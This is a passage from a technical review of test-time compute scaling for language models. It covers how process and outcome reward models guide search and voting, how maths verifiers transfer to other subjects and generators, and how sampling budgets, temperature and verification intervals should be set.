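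This PRM already guided search poorly on familiar problems, and the researchers suspect this was partly because of noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd. Since the search was already discarding most of the correct solutions, it had fewer left to lose on new problems. The small effect on this PRM therefore does not show that PRMs in general work well on new problems.

### How often was selection to blame?

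The researchers also examined failed searches in which the OVM kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator complete each candidate several times (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and counted the candidate as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They attributed 77% to 89% of the failures to selection, meaning the generator wrote valid candidates at some step but the OVM kept none of them. In the rest, the generator wrote no valid candidates. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, selection accounted for 80% of failures with all difficulty levels in training, 84% with level 4 held out and 81% with level 5 held out.

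These figures probably overstate how many failures the verifier causes. Suppose that all 64 candidates have the same 0.1% chance of leading to the correct answer. With 16 completions each, at least one candidate would count as valid 64% of the time, but any eight would include a valid one only 12% of the time. So about half of such steps would count as selection failures, even though no verifier could have chosen better.

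Coverage also favours repeated sampling because it doesn't test whether the correct answer can be identified among the 32. If a proof checker can identify it, coverage is the right measure. Otherwise, an imperfect verifier has to choose from either set of solutions, and repeated sampling may lose much of its lead.

### A maths verifier on science and common sense

Fadeeva and colleagues compared a new sampling rule with existing methods across several subjects, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. They treated MATH as similar to the verifier's training problems and four other datasets as different: OlympiadBench (harder maths), ScienceQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers).

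The main generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Beam search kept five partial solutions and generated five candidate next steps for each. It ranked the extended solutions by the product of their step scores and returned the finished solution with the highest product. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, and the estimated computation relative to generating a single answer.

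| Method | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | ScienceQA | Common-senseQA | Knights and Knaves | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 1 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 21 |
| PRM-weighted vote of 25 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 121 |
| PRM beam search, top solution | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 161 |
| PRM beam search, vote of 5 | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 162 |
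| OVM beam search, top solution | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 101 |

PRM-guided beam search improved accuracy on both sets of maths problems, but on the other three sets it did worse than a single answer while using about 160 times the computation. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%.

Yet weighting votes by the same PRM's scores beat plain majority voting by 3.6 points on ScienceQA and 3.2 on CommonsenseQA, so the scores still contained some information about which answers were correct.

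Much of the damage seems to come from the final choice in beam search. Taking a majority vote among the five finished solutions, instead of returning the top-scoring one, raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 44.8% to 62.1%, slightly better than a vote among five independent samples (59.0%). The search had therefore kept many correct solutions, but the one with the highest score was often wrong.

One reason may be that a solution can score highly if it contains only safe statements. In a maths example from the paper, the task was to find how many terms of a sequence could be prime. The top-scoring solution listed terms one by one up to the 21st without reaching the argument that settles the question. The PRM scored each step at 0.999 or 1.000 because each was correct.

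The OVM results fit this explanation, since an OVM should give a low score to a solution that isn't progressing towards an answer, even if each step is correct. With the OVM guiding it, beam search used about 12,300 tokens per problem instead of 19,800 and beat a single answer on every set. Fadeeva's team trained this OVM only on maths problems, so the unfamiliar subject alone cannot explain the PRM's failure. However, they trained it on the generator's own solutions, so the PRM may have failed partly because the generator was new to it.

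### Where the decline began

Fadeeva and colleagues raised the number of surviving solutions and the number of candidates per survivor together, from 1 to 8. PRM-guided beam search began to lose accuracy when both numbers reached about 3 on ScienceQA and about 5 on OlympiadBench, but it remained competitive on MATH. This matches the beam-width theory of Dalal and colleagues, in which the search has to be narrower when the verifier is less accurate.

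The researchers used only 100 problems from each set, so these starting points are rough. Search can also still help despite a decline. In the main experiment, beam search with five survivors scored 4.9 points higher on OlympiadBench than a single answer did.

In a separate test with random noise added to the verifier's scores, accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. On ScienceQA, beam search lost more accuracy than the proposed sampling rule. Random noise imitates an imprecise verifier, so the test is less informative about a verifier that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer, which is the greater danger in a new subject.

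One example of such a preference is a ScienceQA question about whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because guide words mark the alphabetical range of a page. The verifier gave a score of 0.416 to a solution that answered no, which reasoned that pink is a colour unrelated to either word. It gave 0.001 and 0.074 to two solutions that answered yes. Majority voting chose the right answer, but weighted voting did not.

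The low scores were partly reasonable. Neither solution mentioned alphabetical order, and one argued that the word would not be on the page but still chose "yes". In multiple-choice questions, bad reasoning often leads to a correct answer, so even a good judge of reasoning may choose the wrong option.

### The same verifier with other generators

The results changed when Fadeeva and colleagues used the same PRM with two general-purpose generators.

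| Generator | Problems | Single answer | PRM beam search | Majority vote of 25 | PRM-weighted vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | ScienceQA | 51.7 | 53.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CommonsenseQA | 42.3 | 43.7 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Knights and Knaves | 29.0 | 14.0 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ScienceQA | 68.9 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | CommonsenseQA | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
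| Gemma 3 4B | Knights and Knaves | 60.0 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

With Gemma, beam search was more accurate than a single answer in all three subjects, by 11.7 points on ScienceQA. With Llama, it made little difference on ScienceQA and CommonsenseQA but halved accuracy on the logic puzzles. The harm therefore depends on the combination of subject, generator and verifier.

Weighted voting was more dependable, but it also sometimes scored lower than plain voting. With Llama, it was 2.0 points behind on ScienceQA and 2.4 points behind on the logic puzzles. The researchers also tested ReProbe, a verifier with about 20 million parameters that scores steps using the generator's internal activations. With the Qwen generator, voting weighted by ReProbe's scores reached 43.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 47.8% for plain voting.

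Weighted voting usually loses little, probably because it is close to a majority vote when the verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness. In that case, each answer's total is roughly its number of votes times the average score. Best-of-N with such scores effectively returns a random sample. Weighted voting can do much worse than majority voting only if the verifier tends to score wrong answers above correct ones.

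### Maths verifiers in fourteen subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested a wider range of subjects. They took about 150 questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and generated solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 16 solutions per question, voting weighted by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM beat majority voting by 4.8 points in maths but by only 0.7 points on average in the other subjects. Much of the gain outside maths came from subjects that use maths, with 2.9 points in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, compared with 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

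In the results published for individual subjects, weighted voting never scored more than 0.13 points below majority voting. Best-of-N was riskier, and with maths PRMs it did not beat majority voting outside maths, even in related subjects such as physics and engineering.

The researchers then trained a PRM, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects, which a larger Llama model had labelled step by step. In law, weighted voting with VersaPRM beat majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen maths PRM. To check that VersaPRM had not simply learned the format of the questions, they trained one version on the maths part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size. The mixed version did better in other subjects and slightly better in maths.

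VersaPRM's training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the same generator wrote the solutions to both. Training on many subjects worked by removing most of the difference between the training and test data, so VersaPRM's success does not show that a verifier can handle a subject it has never seen.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of verifier on the same 14 subjects: an outcome scorer and a PRM that output only numbers, and a version of each that writes a critique before its verdict. They then used them for Best-of-N with five generators and on three other question sets, in graduate-level science, medicine and law.

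In a separate maths experiment, the number-only PRM beat the matching outcome scorer, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two were about equal. The outcome scorer that writes critiques did best overall and kept its lead on the new science questions. In medicine and law, both kinds of critique-writing verifier clearly beat the number-only ones, but Lee and colleagues used only two generators in those two fields because the other generators did worse than random guessing. Writing critiques also makes a verifier slower. The best one took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as a number-only verifier.

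### Cases of good transfer

Some verifiers work well on a subject they were not trained for. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on maths and another on programming, both starting from the general model Qwen2.5-72B. They used each to choose among four or eight programs. In twelve comparisons, covering three generators and four coding benchmarks, the maths PRM did better than the programming PRM in eight, tied in two and did worse in two. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated the programs for LiveCodeBench, a single program was correct 14.2% of the time, while majority voting reached 15.6%, the programming PRM 18.7% and the maths PRM 22.6%.

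Several things could explain why this went better than the move from maths to law. Programming is more like maths, and the verifier was about ten times larger than the Qwen PRM that Fadeeva's team used. Its starting model also already knew a lot about programming. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained PRMs on all 14 subjects. A PRM built on a specialised maths model did worse than one built on a general Llama model, which they attribute to the maths model's weaker general knowledge. The programming PRM may also have been a weak baseline, because a language model had labelled its training data.

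With at most eight candidates, the experiment reveals little about how well the maths PRM would choose among hundreds of programs.

Transfer between less closely related tasks has been weaker. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports training a PRM on artificial symbolic problems and testing it on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which a verifier must find the first wrong step. Training on 20,000 examples raised the PRM's average F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100) from 4.1 to 19.2.

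ProcessBench also gives some evidence on harder maths problems. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a PRM trained only on MATH beat Skywork-PRM-1.5B on two sets of olympiad-level problems. The paper calls this strong generalisation from easier to harder problems, but Skywork-PRM-1.5B was a weak baseline, with F1 scores of about 19 on both sets, compared with 48 on MATH.

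### Answers from a new generator

Training a new verifier for every generator is expensive, so people often use one trained on other models' answers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* tested several public PRMs this way on MATH-500, with budgets of 4 to 256 samples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew. Search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting.

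The researchers attribute the poor results to unfamiliar answers, but differences in PRM quality may explain more of the results. The Skywork and Qwen PRMs were not trained on Llama-3.1's answers either, so a new generator is not enough to make a verifier fail. Their training solutions came from Qwen maths models and, for Skywork, also from a fine-tuned Llama 2.

The two RLHFlow PRMs show more clearly what a verifier picks up from its training answers. Both started from the same Llama model, but one was trained on a Mistral model's solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on a DeepSeek model's, which averaged 333. At the same search budget, the second PRM led to solutions with nearly twice as many tokens. In one example, the PRM trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short, wrong answers. The two training sets surely differed in other ways, so length may not be the only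 cause.

Some verifiers also work well with new generators. *GenPRM* (2025) found that its verifier worked well in Best-of-N with answers from Gemma-3-12b-it, as well as those from a Qwen maths model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports that a 7-billion-parameter PRM could usefully guide a generator ten times its size.

### Long solutions and corrected mistakes

Solutions from models that reason at length are difficult for a verifier to evaluate because they have many steps and often include mistakes that the model later corrects.

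The number of steps matters because a PRM has to judge each one. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. A correct solution with 10 steps then has an 18% chance of being rejected, and one with 100 steps has an 87% chance. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how errors vary and correlate between steps, the expected squared error of a PRM's score, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Their bound on an outcome scorer's error does not depend on length.

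The measurements only partly support the theory. On MMLU-Pro, both kinds of PRM became less accurate relative to the outcome scorers as solutions grew longer. Best-of-N also tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions when it used the critique-writing PRM (a correlation of −0.61), but there was almost no such relationship for the number-only PRM (−0.06). With 14 subjects, even a fairly large correlation could be due to chance.

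The critique-writing PRM also had a problem with its training data. To improve the data, the researchers kept only critiques that agreed with the step labels, but few critiques of long solutions did. This filter created a distribution shift, because the PRM learned mostly from short solutions and then had to score longer ones.

PRMs have difficulty with solutions that correct an earlier mistake, because developers usually train them only up to the first wrong step and treat everything after it as wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the correct answer. PRMs did especially badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, while larger outcome scorers did better. Some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, in which case a low score for the reasoning would be fair.

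Fewer tests have used models built for long reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer each law question 16 times. Weighted voting with VersaPRM was slightly better than majority voting, even though VersaPRM was trained on solutions from a much smaller model that was not built for long reasoning. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, write four programs per problem. Choosing among them with the maths PRM raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 36.1% to 41.9%, but a majority vote without a verifier reached 40.1%. On BigCodeBench, the PRM's choice was no better than a single program. Both tests sampled few solutions per problem, so they don't show whether accuracy would fall if the same verifiers chose among hundreds of long solutions.

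## Why does a sampling budget tuned on one workload fail on another?

Suppose a team tunes its sampling budget on problems that the generator solves half the time. Four attempts per problem solve 94% of them, and a fifth would add only three percentage points, so the team settles on four. On problems with a pass rate of 1%, four attempts solve only 4%, and reaching 95% would take 299 attempts. These figures assume a perfect verifier. With an imperfect one, the best budget also depends on the verifier's errors, which affect both the hacking threshold and the useful beam width.

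### The value of one more attempt

Most workloads mix easy and hard problems, so someone has to divide the budget among them. After k attempts at a problem with pass rate p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one more attempt raises it by

value of the next attempt = p × (1 − p)^k,

which is the probability that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds.

| Pass rate | Value after 1 attempt | After 16 attempts | After 100 attempts |
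|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.000008 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.000003 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0085 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

After 16 attempts, the generator has almost certainly solved a problem it passes 50% of the time, so another attempt adds almost nothing. Another attempt also adds little at a pass rate of 0.1%, because it will almost certainly fail. The 17th attempt is about 19 times as likely to produce the first correct answer at a pass rate of 10% as at 0.1%. After k attempts, the chance that the next one produces the first correct answer is highest for problems with a pass rate of 1/(k + 1), which is about 6% after 16 attempts and 1% after 100.

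Each further attempt at a problem is worth less than the one before. The best division therefore comes from always giving the next attempt to the problem where it adds the most. Here are three ways to divide 48 attempts among three invented problems:

| Division | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 5% | Pass rate 0.1% | Expected problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.58 |
| In proportion to 1 − p | 10 | 19 | 19 | 1.64 |
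| Best | 7 | 41 | 0 | 1.87 |

Giving harder problems more attempts beats an equal split here, but it achieves less than a quarter of the possible gain because 19 of the 48 attempts go to the hardest problem, which they will almost certainly not solve. Whether a problem is hopeless depends on the budget. With 3,000 attempts, the best division would give about 2,850 to the hardest problem, 130 to the middle one and 14 to the easy one.

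Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, gives the general solution. Write r for −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The best number of attempts is

k = ln(r/λ) ÷ r,

or zero if r is below λ, a cutoff that falls as the budget grows. The number of attempts rises with r until r is about 2.7 times λ, and then it falls. In the example with 48 attempts, λ is about 0.006. A problem with a pass rate below 0.6% would get nothing, and one with a pass rate of about 1.7% would get the most. The formula is not new. Bae traces it to search theory from the 1950s, and crowdsourcing researchers had also learned to set the most ambiguous items aside.

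### Do harder problems deserve more attempts?

Snell and colleagues (2024) grouped problems by difficulty to decide how the generator used its budget on each problem, but not how large that budget was. Other researchers have since used difficulty to decide how many attempts each problem gets, usually assuming that harder problems need more.

Bae tested several such rules. The best, a calibration rule, gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, up to a cap. Before the cap applies, that means 5 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 59 at 5% and 2,995 at 0.1%. A second rule gives attempts in proportion to each problem's failure rate, 1 − p. A third sorts the problems into thirds by difficulty and gives them attempts in the ratio 21:30:45.

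The attempts came from public collections of stored samples, including the 10,000 per problem that Brown and colleagues released. Each workload had an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, and every rule received the true pass rates. The last three columns show each rule's gain in coverage over an equal split, as a share of the attainable gain. A negative figure means the rule did worse than an equal split.

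| Workload | Average pass rate | Attainable gain (points) | Calibration rule | In proportion to 1 − p | Thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
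| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

The calibration rule captured at least half of the gain on workloads that the generator mostly solves within the budget, and at most 13% on hard ones. The same MATH problems can belong to either group, depending on the generator. With Pythia-1.4B, most problems would need far more attempts than the budget allows, so the calibration rule hits its cap on almost every problem and splits the budget equally. The rule based on thirds does worse because it moves attempts towards the problems least likely to benefit from them.

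The average number of attempts multiplied by the average pass rate gives the expected number of correct answers per problem, which is a rough guide to how much of the gain the calibration rule will capture. In Bae's data, the rule captured at least half of the gain when this number was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No workload fell in between.

The table reports gains in coverage, so the user would still have to find the correct attempt, although Bae describes this as the case without a verifier. Majority voting would rarely find it at a pass rate of 5%, so most users would gain less than the table shows.

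Knowing the true pass rates is also unrealistic. When Bae replaced them with a similar model's pass rates on the same problems, allocating attempts by marginal value still gained 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH with the Pythia models. On CodeContests, it gained 2.6 points with Llama-3-8B and almost nothing with Llama-3-70B. The calibration rule gained almost nothing in any of these tests. Using only MATH's official difficulty levels, every rule gained about 0.7 points.

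To find out how common it is to give harder inputs more attempts, Bae surveyed 221 papers that divide computation unevenly among inputs. At least 13 give the hardest inputs the most attempts without a rule for giving up on an input. Most of the others divide something else, such as reasoning length. An automated filter chose the 221 papers, and language models did much of the classification. Two rounds of classification agreed on 41 of 50 papers, so the count is approximate.

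In the 13 methods' own tests, the expected number of correct answers per problem was often above 4 where Bae could estimate it. Giving harder problems more attempts works well in that range, and the survey does not show that the methods failed in those tests. The same rule can fail with a weaker generator, a harder problem set or a smaller budget.

### Choosing the next problem with a verifier

When a program can check every answer, the system can work on one problem at a time and drop it as soon as an answer passes. Bae's baseline for this case gives each unsolved problem one attempt per round.

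If nothing distinguishes the problems in advance, taking turns is the best policy. Each failure lowers a problem's estimated pass rate, so the best problem to try next is always one with the fewest failures. Bae tested three more elaborate policies, including Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible pass rate for each problem from the current estimate and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Without information about individual problems, none beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points.

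Past results from a related model raised the solve rate. On MATH, with Pythia-1.4B and an average of 16 attempts per problem, taking turns solved 14% of the problems, while Thompson sampling solved 27% when it started from Pythia-6.9B's results on the same problems. The other two policies did about equally well, so the gain came from those results, not the choice of policy.

Thompson sampling's advantage over taking turns depends on how accurate its information is. Bae added noise to the larger model's record and measured how well its ranking of the problems still matched the true one. Thompson sampling gained 12.2 points over taking turns at a rank correlation of 0.93, 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42, but lost 0.8 points at 0.29.

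Ways of estimating difficulty with less compute mostly gave too little information. Gemini and Claude rated the problems from their text, but their ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' pass rates and added at most 1.7 points. They were much better at predicting which problems would be hard for Llama-3-70B. Sampling a smaller model first used more compute than the gain justified. A few samples also reveal very little about how hard a difficult problem is. Sixteen attempts all fail 85% of the time on a problem with a 1% pass rate and 98% of the time on one with a 0.1% pass rate, although the first pass rate is ten times the second.

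A good record can also reduce the number of problems solved on an easier workload. Bae generated new samples from Qwen2.5 models on 200 hard MATH-500 problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 16 attempts per problem, taking turns among the problems solved 91.0% of them, and allocating attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model's record lowered this by 4.2 points. Nearly all the possible improvement was in the few problems still unsolved, and allocating attempts by the record left fewer for those problems. Mixing the record with a prior that treats all problems alike removed the loss, but Bae chose the most successful mixture after seeing the results.

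### False acceptances remove the gain

Those results assume a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Bae also simulated false acceptances on MATH with Pythia-1.4B, again with 16 attempts per problem. Once the verifier accepts an answer, its problem leaves the pool, even if the answer is wrong.

| False acceptance rate | Solved by taking turns | Wrong answer accepted | Gain from the related model's record (points) |
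|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 0% | 11.1 |
| 1% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 10.1 |
| 2% | 14.2% | 30.3% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.7% | 79.4% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0.0 |

At a false acceptance rate of 5%, an unsolvable problem has a 56% chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts, which removes it from the pool. Its unused attempts then go to the remaining problems, making false acceptances more likely there too. Eventually almost every problem has an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and the order in which the system tried the problems hardly matters. False rejections did much less damage; a rate of 20% left the gain about as large as before.

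A verifier that is good enough for a small budget may be too weak for a larger one, because the tolerable false acceptance rate shrinks as the budget grows. In Bae's model of this workload, half of the largest possible gain is lost when the average number of attempts multiplied by the false acceptance rate reaches about 0.25. That is a rate of 6% with 4 attempts per problem, 1.6% with 16 and 0.4% with 64.

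Most learned verifiers performed poorly. On GPQA science questions that Llama-3.1-8B rarely solves, nine reward models distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as random guessing would. A Qwen process reward model did better on hard MATH-500 problems, achieving about half the gain possible with a perfect verifier.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from replaying stored samples of older, small models. The largest open model among them has 70 billion parameters, and none of them is a current frontier reasoning model. The formula for the value of an attempt would also apply to frontier reasoning models, but the gains could be much larger or smaller. A related model's record is also available only for problems it has already been run on, such as benchmark problems, and not for a user's new question.

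### Temperature

At temperature T, the generator picks each word with a probability proportional to its ordinary probability raised to the power 1/T. If two words could come next, with ordinary probabilities of 90% and 10%, the generator picks the less likely one 1% of the time at T = 0.5 and 19% at T = 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more unusual solutions, both right and wrong.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, varied the temperature on MATH-500 with two generators, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. As the temperature rose, the accuracy of Best-of-N with a reward model fell steadily. Coverage and the accuracy of majority voting hardly changed until the temperature was high, above 0.9 for Qwen. The samples still included correct answers, but the reward model selected them less often.

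A high temperature can be the better choice when the verifier is more reliable. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write programs for HumanEval and counted a task as solved if any program passed the hidden tests. Higher temperatures generally increased the number of tasks solved. Under this measure, unusual wrong programs do no harm because the tests reject them, and one correct program, however unusual, is enough to solve the task.

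The best temperature thus depends on the verifier and on the number of samples, because variety doesn't help when the generator produces only one answer. The two studies also used different generators and tasks, so they don't isolate the verifier's effect.

Changing the prompt is another way to vary the samples. On MBPP, Wang and colleagues raised coverage at 100 samples from 82.1% to 89.9% by adding different problem-solving instructions to the prompt. Adding irrelevant text instead gave 81.6%. They also found that varied prompts may not help majority voting.

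### Rare wrong answers and easy problems

Li and colleagues attribute the effect of temperature to how reward models score rare answers. For each problem, they took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many samples gave the same final answer, which was usually fewer than five. Like Gao and colleagues, they blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Such answers become more common with more samples or a higher temperature.

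Part of this pattern could arise by chance. If a generator's wrong solutions scatter over many answers, the highest-scoring wrong solution will usually have a rare answer even if the scores are random. A second measurement supports the explanation more directly. As the number of samples grew, the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often with reward models than with majority voting.

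The same study compared Best-of-N with majority voting, using 32 samples per problem. It grouped the problems into five difficulty levels by the generator's pass rate, estimated from ten samples. Majority voting did better on the easiest problems and Best-of-N on the hardest. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a vote among 32 samples is almost never wrong, so a reward model can do little better and may do worse. At 10%, the vote usually fails, but even an unreliable reward model may pick out a correct answer.

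The method that wins on one workload can therefore be the wrong choice for another. A benchmark's average difficulty doesn't reliably predict which method will win. GSM8K is easy for both generators, but Best-of-N with a PRM still beat majority voting, by 87% to 83% with Qwen and 95% to 91% with Llama. The two methods tied when Best-of-N used an outcome scorer instead. So the reward model also matters, and even an easy benchmark contains some problems that majority voting gets wrong.

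Li and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree in Monte Carlo tree search. The best width was five continuations per partial solution, and wider trees did worse. Shallow trees, with a depth of three or five, did better than deep ones. The researchers conclude that exploring too many intermediate states hurts performance. They found these values using their own generators, reward models and maths problems, so there is no particular reason to expect a width of five to be best on another system.

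### How often to check partial solutions

Beam search normally calls the verifier after every step, and Best-of-N calls it only at the end. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested the range in between with VG-Search, which calls the verifier every g steps. After each check, the search keeps the best partial solutions and extends each by g − 1 steps without checking. It then generates several alternatives for the next step and checks those.

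Checking less often saves a lot of computation. Suppose solutions have 12 steps and the search keeps 16 partial solutions, with four alternatives for each. If the verifier checks after every step (g = 1), the generator writes 16 × 4 × 12 = 768 steps and the verifier scores all of them. If it checks after every third step (g = 3), there are four rounds, so the generator writes 16 × (2 + 4) × 4 = 384 steps and the verifier scores 256.

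On MATH-500, the best interval depended on the generator:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with g = 3, which beat checking every step by about four points at its peak. It reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computation that g = 1 needed for slightly less.
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with g = 2, and g = 4 hurt.
- Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in maths, did best with a check after every step.

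Chen and colleagues reason that a strong generator can write several correct steps in a row, so the search can use the saved computation to keep more partial solutions. The middle case is harder to interpret because they paired its generator with a larger verifier than they used for the other two.

Frequent checks were safer when the compute budget was small, but longer intervals between checks became more competitive as the budget grew. At high budgets, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checked every step.

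The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Within MATH, the harder levels needed more frequent checks to stay within 95% of the accuracy at g = 1. But on AIME, which has 90 much harder contest problems, all three pairs of models tended to do better with less frequent checks at medium and large budgets. The researchers suggest that AIME rewards broader exploration, or that the verifier's step scores are less useful there. If the second explanation is right, the generator needs more guidance on harder problems but gets worse guidance from the verifier, so a rule learned from MATH's difficulty levels would fail on AIME.

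Chen and colleagues built such a rule, which chooses g for each MATH difficulty level and number of samples. They tuned it on 250 MATH problems outside the test set. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 samples, it reached 90.1% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for Best-of-N, and used about half the computation. Their largest reported gain over Best-of-N, 3.6 points, came from a version that chose g on the test problems. The version tuned on separate problems gained at most 3.2 points over Best-of-N and beat DVTS, which runs several separate tree searches, by less than one point at every budget. Since the tuning problems came from the same benchmark and carried its difficulty labels, these results don't show whether the rule works elsewhere.

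### Can a controller set the budget?

An obvious remedy is to have a controller choose the settings for each problem, but the signal it relies on can be as specific to one workload as a fixed budget. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the confidence that the generator states with each answer. *CoRefine* (2026) also uses confidence, to guide repeated revision of an answer. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) starts from features of the problem's text, and *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) relies on a PRM.

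| Controller | Signal | What it decides | How researchers set it | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Stated confidence | When to stop sampling | Training on maths, science and logic, then a threshold adjusted on the test sets | The same test sets, some in other subjects |
| *CoRefine* | Confidence patterns | When to stop revising | Training on one maths contest | The same contest and other maths contests |
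| Kashaniyan and Jannesari | Text complexity and confidence | Number of samples | By hand | Maths and science questions |
| Bilal and colleagues | PRM scores and a prompted model's choices | Search method, width and final answer | Prompts written by hand | Maths problems |
| Bae | A related model's past results | Which problem to try next | Half of the problems | The other half |

Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Yang and colleagues first trained the generator to rate its confidence more accurately, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their controller divides each rating by 10, adds up the results for each final answer, and stops when the leading answer is far enough ahead. If all samples so far agree and their total is c, the stopping score is 1 − 0.5^(c+1). Three matching answers score 0.92 if each is rated 9 and 0.73 if each is rated 3.

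On three text datasets outside the training data, the controller matched the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote with an average of 5.2 samples. An older method that uses only agreement among answers needed 12.9. However, these results relied on adjusting the stopping threshold on each group of test sets until the accuracy matched. A user would have to choose the threshold before knowing the answers, and might choose one that stops too early. The calibration training also seems essential, since without it, the model gained little from this controller compared with the older method.

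*CoRefine* includes the clearest test of transfer. Controllers averaged 95.6% accuracy on the maths contest they were trained on and 94.6% on a different one, though accuracy fell to 90.2% in the worst transfers. The paper concludes that the confidence patterns do not depend on the task, but that is too broad because all four tasks were maths contests.

The controller by Kashaniyan and Jannesari scores a prompt by features such as its length, digits and mathematical symbols, then uses fixed rules to turn the score into a number of samples between one and eight. It is meant to give harder prompts more samples, but it gave the harder MATH problems fewer than the GSM8K ones, saving 11% to 15% of the samples on MATH and 1% to 4% on GSM8K. Apparently a short, dense maths problem can look simpler by these features than a long word problem about shopping.

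Accuracy stayed close to the level reached with eight samples for every problem, although it dropped by 1.8 points with one generator on MATH. Small differences in these tests mean little, since two versions of the system that both used eight samples for every MATH problem scored 57.4% and 60.1%. For the main comparison, the researchers turned off the short draft answer that the controller normally uses to measure confidence, so the results provide little evidence about that signal.

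Bilal and colleagues had a language model choose a search method and its width for each problem, repeated this ten times, and let a maths PRM pick the final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.2% for a single answer to 81.4%, while using the same PRM to choose among ten ordinary answers gave only 72.0%. However, several of the 36 combinations of fixed settings in the paper also reached 81.4%, without choosing a method for each problem. Another fixed combination, which ran ten rounds of a single step-by-step solution each, scored 81.2% even though it closely resembles the ten-answer baseline.

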